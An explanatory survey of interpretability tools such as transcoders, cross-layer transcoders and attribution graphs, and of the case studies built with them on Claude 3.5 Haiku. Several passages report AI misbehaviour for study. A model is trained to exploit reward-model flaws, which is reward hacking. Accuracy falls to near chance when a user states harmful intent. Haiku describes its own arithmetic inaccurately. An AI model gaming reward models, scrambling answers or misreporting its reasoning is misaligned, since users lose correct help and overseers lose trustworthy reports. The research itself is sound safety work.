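- Interference weights: when features overlap, the weights connect some that have nothing to do with each other.
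- Zooming out: an account of all the small parts would still leave open how to understand the model as a whole.

Larger dictionaries help only with missing features, and Olah thought some of those might be too rare for researchers ever to find. He compared them to dark matter. The other four hurdles concern how a model arranges and connects its features, which a dictionary for one layer can't show.

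### Imitating a layer instead of describing it

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but not how the model computes the activations at the next. Suppose researchers have one dictionary of features for the residual stream before an MLP layer and another for the layer's output. A typical feature involves many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. The effect of a feature in the first dictionary on a feature in the second therefore depends on which neurons are already firing, which depends on the rest of the prompt.

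Researchers can still measure the effect on a single prompt by changing the earlier feature and watching the later one. They might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but they wouldn't know whether English surnames activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP layer. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, including a detecting direction eᵢ and an output direction dᵢ for each feature. But it takes the MLP layer's input x, and training compares its output ŷ with the layer's output y:

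loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The features therefore take over the work of the neurons, and only a few of them are active at a time.

Connections between features then become simple. If feature s writes to the stream in one layer and feature t reads from it in a later one, the direct contribution of s to t at the same token is

fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The strength fₛ changes with the prompt, but the product dₛ · eₜ is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the transcoders' weights without running the model. This product is the counterpart of the virtual weights of 2021, but it connects features instead of whole layers.

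The idea came partly from Anthropic. In Anthropic's January 2024 notes, four members of the team reported early experiments with sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They couldn't yet say whether the features were better or worse than an autoencoder's, but they saw that the method would extend the linear analysis of 2021 to MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the method in detail outside the company in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), using public models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They thank Joshua Batson, one of the four Anthropic researchers, for a discussion that inspired their work.

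Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so imitating the layer didn't seem to make features harder to interpret. At a given sparsity, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders did, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

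They also tried to work out what a feature does from its connections, without looking at any text that activates it. In GPT-2 small, one feature in the ninth layer received input from features for semicolons at the current token and from features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then looked at the text and found they were right. This is a stricter test than explaining a feature whose meaning is already known, because the researchers couldn't favor connections that fit what they expected.

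### One feature for many layers

Transcoders trained separately on each layer still produce many duplicates, because a feature often persists in the residual stream for several layers. In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues illustrated this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* with a hypothetical model in which two features combine to form a third. Separate dictionaries for five layers would list 13 features, most of which only pass the same information along. An ideal description would have three features, with an arrow from each of the first two to the third.

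Their solution, the crosscoder, is an autoencoder that works on several layers at once. It computes a single strength for each feature from the activations of all the layers, then uses a different output direction in each layer to reconstruct them. If aˡ is the activation at layer l,

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢˡ · aˡ + cᵢ)

âˡ = bˡ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢˡ

The loss is the sum of all the layers' reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty. Two directions in different layers belong to the same feature if they are active on the same tokens, even if the directions differ. This was important because many features in an 18-layer research model changed direction considerably from layer to layer.

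For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders. But at large scales it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so would a model that computes a feature in one layer and amplifies it in the next.

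Lindsey and colleagues also warned that a simpler diagram could be less accurate. If a model passes a feature along in ten steps, a diagram with one step describes a different mechanism. The same concern applies to the team's next tool.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two ideas. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, like a transcoder feature, and helps to imitate the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a feature i that reads at layer l,

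fᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · xˡ)

The imitation of MLP layer m adds up the contributions of every feature that reads at layer m or earlier:

ŷᵐ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵐ

Training adjusts all the features in all the layers together to minimize

loss = Σₘ ‖yᵐ − ŷᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ fᵢ)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one list, and c is a constant that the researchers choose. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off near 1: tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. A strongly active feature therefore costs little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes close to counting active features, unlike the penalty of 2023, which kept growing with strength.

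The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on its 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Each feature has an output direction for every layer it writes to, on average about half the layers in the model. The team estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU.

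The largest version for the research model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

A harder test replaces all the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. The attention heads work as usual but receive slightly wrong inputs, and errors in early layers affect everything after them. On the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy ones, so the match on ordinary text could well be higher.

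### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

The team therefore built a more accurate version for each prompt it wanted to study, called the local replacement model. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. They then make two changes to the replacement model:

1. They reuse the recorded attention patterns, as in 2021, and the recorded scaling factors from layer normalization.
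2. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it.

The local version gives exactly the same output as the original because the added error terms make up any difference. Even a very bad transcoder would match, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. The error terms do show how much of the computation the features leave unexplained.

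With attention and normalization held constant, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold on each feature. The input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and the team draws these contributions as an attribution graph. The graph contains the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each token, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

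Aₛₜ = fₛ × wₛₜ

Researchers compute the weight wₛₜ by summing over every path that runs from the output directions of s to the detecting direction of t without passing through another MLP layer. A path can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads. Each head multiplies the signal by its OV circuit and by the fraction of its attention that goes to the earlier token. In practice, one backward pass through the model gives the weights of all the arrows into a feature. The same calculation works with ordinary transcoders, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses to study a model that also processes images.

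### A small graph by hand

Suppose a model completes "A baby cat is a" with "kitten". Its residual stream has only two numbers, and three features are active. "Young" fires on "baby" and "cat" fires on "cat", both in the first layer with strength 2. "Say kitten" fires in the third layer at the final token, and its detecting direction is (1, 2). One attention head, just before the third MLP layer, copies information to the final token. Its attention weights are 40% on "baby" and 60% on "cat".

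"Young" writes (0.5, 0) to the first layer's output and (0.5, 0.5) to the second's, or (1, 0.5) in total. Multiplying this by the detecting direction gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The head passes on 40% of that, so the weight is 0.8, and the arrow is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. "Cat" writes (0.5, 1) in total, which gives 2.5. The head passes on 60%, so the weight is 1.5 and the arrow is 3.0. The remaining values below are simply given:

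| From | To | Strength × weight | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "young" | "say kitten" | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "cat" | "say kitten" | 2 × 1.5 | 3.0 |
| error term | "say kitten" | | 0.4 |
| "say kitten" | score of "kitten" | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "cat" | score of "kitten" | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "young" | score of "kitten" | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |

The arrows into "say kitten" add up to 5.0, which is above its threshold and becomes its strength. The arrows into the output add up to a score of 4.0.

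To see how much each part matters, researchers divide the weight of each arrow entering a node by the total weight of all the arrows entering it. "Say kitten" supplies 75% of the output's score, "cat" 20% and "young" 5%. "Cat" also supplies 60% of the input to "say kitten", so its total influence on the output is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65. "Young" supplies 32% of that input and the error term 8%, so their totals are 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.29 and 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06.

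The graph also predicts what would happen if someone changed a feature. If "young" went from 2 to −2, the input to "say kitten" would fall from 5.0 to −1.6 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 1.8. The score of "kitten" would then fall from 4.0 to 1.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.68.

### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The team calculates influence as in the example, but over paths of every length. If the table A holds each node's share of the input to every other node, the sum A + A² + A³ + … covers paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the arrows between them in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%.

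This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from features and tokens, and how much from error terms:

- The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs and gives more weight to influential nodes.
- The replacement score counts only complete paths from the prompt's tokens to the output.

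If an explanation is a chain of three steps, and 10% of the input at each step comes from an error term, the completeness score is 0.90 but the replacement score is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

On one text, the graph from the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37, because errors can enter at more points in their longer chains. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library, reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8, but on much smaller models than Haiku.

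Pruning lowers the scores, because everything it removes counts as error. On a prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.87. Keeping 80%, the default, left 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70.

Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers combine the three features into one box in the diagram. The finished diagram has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and from those features to "DAG".

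The researchers formed these groups by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. Some groups include polysemantic features. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the group for Jordan contains a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much of a model's behavior the simplified diagrams explain, and left readers to judge whether the groups make sense. The diagrams therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgment, although the arrows in the underlying graphs are calculated.

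### Testing the graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which could produce the same output as the original model through different computations. To check for this, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the effects with predictions from the graph.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its output directions to each layer could count its effect twice, because the change in layer 2, for example, might already cause part of the change in layer 3. To avoid this, the team recorded every MLP output in a normal run. In a second run, they used the recorded outputs plus the desired change up to a chosen layer, then let the rest of the model compute as usual. They kept the attention patterns fixed throughout.

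In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "Group" features cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely completion became "ADA", at 85%, and other candidates included "DAM" and "DAN". The model still used the D and the A but no longer the final G, as the graph suggests. In the Michael Jordan example, the research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Suppressing either the "sport" features or the Jordan features strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less, which fits a graph with two parallel paths.

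These tests are weaker than they look. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, because both come from the same multiplication. Only indirect effects really test the graph, such as whether suppressing one feature weakens another that it activates through a third. The researchers also tried several layers for each intervention and reported the layer with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well beyond zero. Suppressing the feature for the letter A did little at the usual strength and had a clear effect only at five times that strength.

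Attribution graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. The researchers tested this on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and recording what happened to the features downstream. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the effect in the original model was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

They are much worse at predicting exactly what a change will do several layers later. The researchers made the same changes in the original and local replacement models and compared how their activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The agreement then declined with every layer, and the sizes of the shifts diverged even more than their directions. Larger dictionaries matched the original model's shifts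 slightly less well, although they reconstructed its activations better. The transcoder is trained to produce the right outputs, but not to produce them in the same way as the model.

Combining layers also hides some mechanisms. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph doesn't show this. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the model in the way Lindsey and colleagues warned about.

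### Why a graph holds for one prompt only

Ameisen and colleagues describe the ideal as a diagram of interpretable units with interpretable connections that are valid for every input. An attribution graph is valid only for the input it was built from, because its attention patterns, scaling factors and error terms come from a single run and it omits every feature that was inactive. If "baby cat" becomes "baby dog" in the example above, the head may divide its attention differently, which would change the weights as well as the strengths. As in 2021, freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

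Part of each connection does stay the same. When two features communicate through the residual stream at the same token, their weight depends only on the transcoder:

Vₛₜ = (Σₘ dₛᵐ) · eₜ

where the sum covers the layers from the one where s reads up to the one just before t. In principle, researchers could calculate this number for every pair of features and get a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model, except for the connections that pass through attention heads.

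Interference weights are a problem here because millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. The team looked at a feature in the research model that promotes the names of games, and many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a substantial share of even the strongest positive weights connected features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. An attribution graph mostly avoids this problem because it contains only features that are active on the same prompt.

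To filter out the interference, the team multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

Vₛₜ × (average of fₛ fₜ) / (average of fₜ)

Suppose two features are each connected to t with a weight of 2. If one has an average strength of 1.5 when t is active, its adjusted weight is 3, and if the other is never active at the same time as t, its adjusted weight is 0. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

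The method worked best in arithmetic, where the researchers could restrict the diagram to features that are active on sums of two numbers below 100. They could then interpret most connections even without the adjustment. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for adding 6 and 9, and from others for adding 7 and 8.

Outside such narrow areas, the team found most of the general connections hard to understand. The adjustment gave large values to some connections whose original weights were tiny, so it did more than remove interference. It can also hide inhibition, because if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight between them is zero.

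## 2025 to 2026: What attribution graphs found, missed and needed

In March 2025, the team published the method along with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers tested each graph by changing groups of features in the original model, and gave the most weight to how these changes affected the model's answers.

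### From Dallas to Austin in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorized that "Austin" follows sentences like this one.

The graph contained both a route through Texas and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. In the first route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features that promote "Austin".

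When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "name a capital" features and left the Texas features unchanged. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model no longer answered with a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they substituted places that aren't US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly, and such places may fit this circuit less naturally.

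The team had found intermediate features like these in 2024, while studying how Sonnet named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The graph also showed how the features were connected, so the researchers could predict which ones would change.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In another case, the researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced "rabbit" back through the graph, an important part of the path ran through the line break before the second line. There, features for rhymes with "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

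To see where this choice takes effect, the researchers suppressed both candidates and raised a feature for "green" found in another poem. They intervened on one token at a time, and the last word changed only when that token was the line break.

The planned ending also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like" through features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led to a different transition that suited "habit". The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem opened with "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Haiku normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

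These experiments are good evidence that Haiku sometimes picks an ending and writes toward it, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Addition without carrying

People who add 36 and 59 on paper add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Haiku does something else. The researchers recorded how strongly each feature fired on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which made the features' roles unusually easy to identify. The graph for 36 + 59 had two parallel paths:

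- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They also computed a graph for the conversational version of the question and found the same features as before, so the wording hadn't changed the method. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of doing arithmetic developed separately because it gave correct predictions.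 A model can therefore describe its own reasoning incorrectly without lying, so its description shouldn't be treated as a record of that reasoning.

The feature for 6 + 9 also fired in text that contained no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume number is the number of years since 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the original sum, because the model has to infer that the citation requires addition.

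### About a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku but not how common they are. When the method worked, an experienced researcher could spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, although testing that picture took longer.

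The low success rate matters most for safety. In one case study, the team examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The graphs showed that features for these flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the flaws had nothing to do with the topic. This surprised the researchers and suggested a way to look for a model's ingrained habits. But they warned that if the method found no problem in a model, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

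### Explaining where a head attends

One common reason the graphs failed was that they freeze attention patterns. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prediction had an arrow from the first "Sally" to the second, but it didn't show why the model attended to the first. The team could explain this kind of prediction with induction heads in 2021, so the new method was worse in this respect.

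In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. They returned to the QK circuit. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of the residual stream at the current token, the matrix QᵀK, and the stream at the earlier token. If a sparse autoencoder has split both streams into features, the product splits too:

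score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · QᵀK dⱼ) + terms for the biases and errors

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, and gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier one. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, this pair of features adds 3 to the score. Researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their contributions to see which features at the two tokens most affected the head's score.

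Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried the information behind each arrow in the graph. This is hard when two features are many layers apart, because information can pass through a different head, or none, in each layer. With 12 heads per layer and 10 layers in between, there are 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by placing an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer and the part due to attention is a sum over that layer's heads.

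This solution gave up the linear connections through MLP layers that transcoders had provided. The researchers had also considered multitoken transcoders, which imitate attention by giving each feature its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns, according to the team's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. However, the errors of these transcoders built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs.

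With the new method, the "Aunt Sally" graph showed the two steps of an induction head. At "Sally", some heads attended to a title before a name and copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could attend to at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to do this in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

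The method also settled some questions that the March graphs had left open. Given a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku correctly completes it with "grand" (large). In the March study, the team found that much of this computation uses the same features in English, French and Chinese, but couldn't explain how "small" turned into "large". Kamath and colleagues traced this step to a limited set of attention heads, which respond to features for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested synonyms of "petit" instead.

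On multiple-choice questions, attention heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers. When the researchers suppressed this feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model switched to the wrong option. They couldn't fully explain how the model determined which answer was correct, because error terms hid part of the computation.

Another result contradicted the team's expectations. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended to "banana" if the color fitted, and another group did so if it didn't. The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalled the color of bananas and compared it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' query input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. In a version of the test that Elhage and colleagues had applied to induction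 heads in 2021, the eigenvalues of the heads' QK matrices were mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second.

The method explains a head's scores better than it explains the final attention pattern. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), from outside Anthropic, splits up the scores in another way. It attributes them to particular subspaces and measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

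### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In Anthropic's November 2025 notes, Purvi Goel, Wes Gurnee, Rowan Wang and Joshua Batson used attention tracing to study a safety-related behavior. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers considered three explanations:

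1. **The model no longer knows the answer.** The "correct answer" feature still fired more strongly on the right option in 93% of cases, so in most cases it did know.
2. **The model selects the right option and a later step reverses the choice.** In that case, the heads that select answers would still have attended mainly to the right option. Often they didn't.
3. **Something disrupts those heads.** This explanation fitted best.

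One feature that stood out fires in ordinary text when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. In the heads that select answers, it interacted with features for harmful phrases and lowered the attention score, by 3.4 standard deviations relative to the average interaction between random pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, so it seemed to interfere with the choice without acting on correct answers specifically. Suppressing this feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%.

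The model's 48.1% accuracy is very close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Deliberately picking the wrong option every time would have produced accuracy near zero. The result therefore looks more like a refusal mechanism that scrambles the choice than a plan to mislead the user, although the two would have been easy to confuse from the answers alone.

The account is incomplete. Suppressing the feature for harmful phrases on the correct option didn't reliably restore the answer, although it should have under the proposed mechanism. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, still scored 100% with the harmful statements included, so that later training must have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

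### Features that matter because they are off

An attribution graph shows only active features, but a model's behavior can depend on a feature that other features have suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when it responds to a question. Features for well-known people and for questions with familiar answers suppress these default features. In one hallucination, Haiku was asked to name a researcher's paper, and recognizing the researcher's name was apparently enough to suppress the features for being unable to answer.

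To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features are off, and these features don't appear in the graph. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one prompt in each pair. This works if researchers already have an idea of what might be missing; otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. The team suggested removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones turn on, but it has no general solution.

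### Error terms and a different kind of part

On some prompts, the error terms hid nearly all of the model's computation. For one request that Haiku refused, almost every node on a stretch of garbled text was an error term, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but the addition study suggested that this could become extremely inefficient, because a transcoder needs a separate feature for each entry in the addition table, such as 6 + 9.

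If a model places the ten last digits around a circle, like hours on a clock, it can add 9 to any digit with the same nine-step rotation. A transcoder can't represent this rotation directly, because each of its features always writes in the same direction. It has to use a different feature for each digit.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed replacing these features with small matrices, called transforms. The imitation of an MLP layer becomes

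ŷ = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × Uₜ Vₜ x

The first factor determines whether transform t is active, much as in a transcoder. But an active transform multiplies the input x by the matrix UₜVₜ, so what it writes depends on x. The researchers limited most transforms to a few directions because thousands of full matrices would have too many parameters. For every transform that could write in 512 independent directions, they used two with 256, four with 128, eight with 64 and 16 with 32.

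On the middle layer of Haiku, the smallest mixtures of transforms reconstructed the layer's output better at a given sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer research model, the researchers also compared Jacobians, tables showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The mixtures matched the original layer's Jacobian considerably better than transcoders did, and larger transcoders matched it worse than smaller ones.

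The mixtures are harder to use because a transform has no fixed output direction. Researchers also need a dictionary of features for the residual stream, and the transforms become labels on the arrows between those features. Some of the labels were puzzling. In one graph, a "France" transform linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which explains little. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) independently developed a very similar method, in which the transforms share parameters instead of being limited to a few directions.

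### Counting along a curve

The clock example also raises the question of whether individual features are the right unit of analysis. If ten features represent ten points on a circle, the natural unit may be the circle. The team studied such a case in detail in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., October 2025).

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, although it receives text as tokens of varying length. They found that it represents the count as a position along a curve in activation space. Each feature fires for a limited range of counts, and these ranges overlap along the curve. The researchers compared the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The model adds up token lengths to find its position on the curve, and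 attention heads then twist the curve to compute how much room is left on the line.

A list of these features would be accurate, but it would make one quantity in the model look like many separate facts. The study still aimed to explain a computation inside the model, but it treated the curve as the unit of analysis and individual features as points along it.

Outside researchers have found similar curves for some quantities but not others. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the line-breaking analysis to public models and also reports features that rise and fall with position. Automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tests three public models on four other ordered quantities, including the depth of nested brackets and the size of numbers. It reports simple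 curves when the model could read the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure.

### The right output by another route

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) wrote that when the team moved from autoencoders to transcoders, he had underestimated the risk that a transcoder could produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. A transcoder can misstate how the model works because it describes a computation. An autoencoder describes what the model represents, so a poor dictionary makes the model harder to understand but doesn't give a false account of its mechanism.

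Olah demonstrated this with a network that solves the absolute-value task from 2022 exactly. A transcoder normally finds the same solution, with two features per entry. Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data, an input whose first three entries were 1 and the rest 0. The correct solution needs three active features for this input, but the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected the whole input and produced the whole output, which reduced the sparsity penalty. The original network had memorized nothing, so the extra feature described a mechanism the network didn't have.

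The difference is visible in the Jacobians. Each output of the original network depends only on its own input, but the transcoder's memorized feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the false feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. He didn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition should blur the original model's Jacobian.

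*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an outside study, reports a further weakness of cross-layer transcoders. The study used a two-layer network built by hand to compute whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

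The sparsity penalty favors this kind of shortcut. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the penalty uses the length of the four vectors joined together, which is 2, not 4. Using new features in a later layer adds more. The toy network had only 16 possible inputs, which kept a lookup table unusually small, but there were signs of the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

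This weakness affects the March 2025 case studies unevenly. A transcoder that skips steps would tend to hide an intermediate concept such as Texas, not invent one, and replacing Texas with California confirmed that step in the original model. The direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because this bias could create or exaggerate such a connection. In general, a graph that shows no intermediate steps is poor evidence that the model took none.

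### Tests by other researchers

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a computation that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number larger than 11. Research from 2023 had identified neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

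Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. It had 79 active features per token and 59% token accuracy, broadly in line with Anthropic's results. The graph contained features that promoted larger numbers, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but the graph matched that study's findings only loosely. One of the most influential features favored years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another acted only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

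The graph also contained a feature that promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it fired before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire selected the features using only one prompt and examined each one's effect on the output separately, which may explain some of the differences from the known circuit. The test shows that the method finds relevant parts, but it doesn't show that the method finds the same circuit as a careful analysis of neurons.

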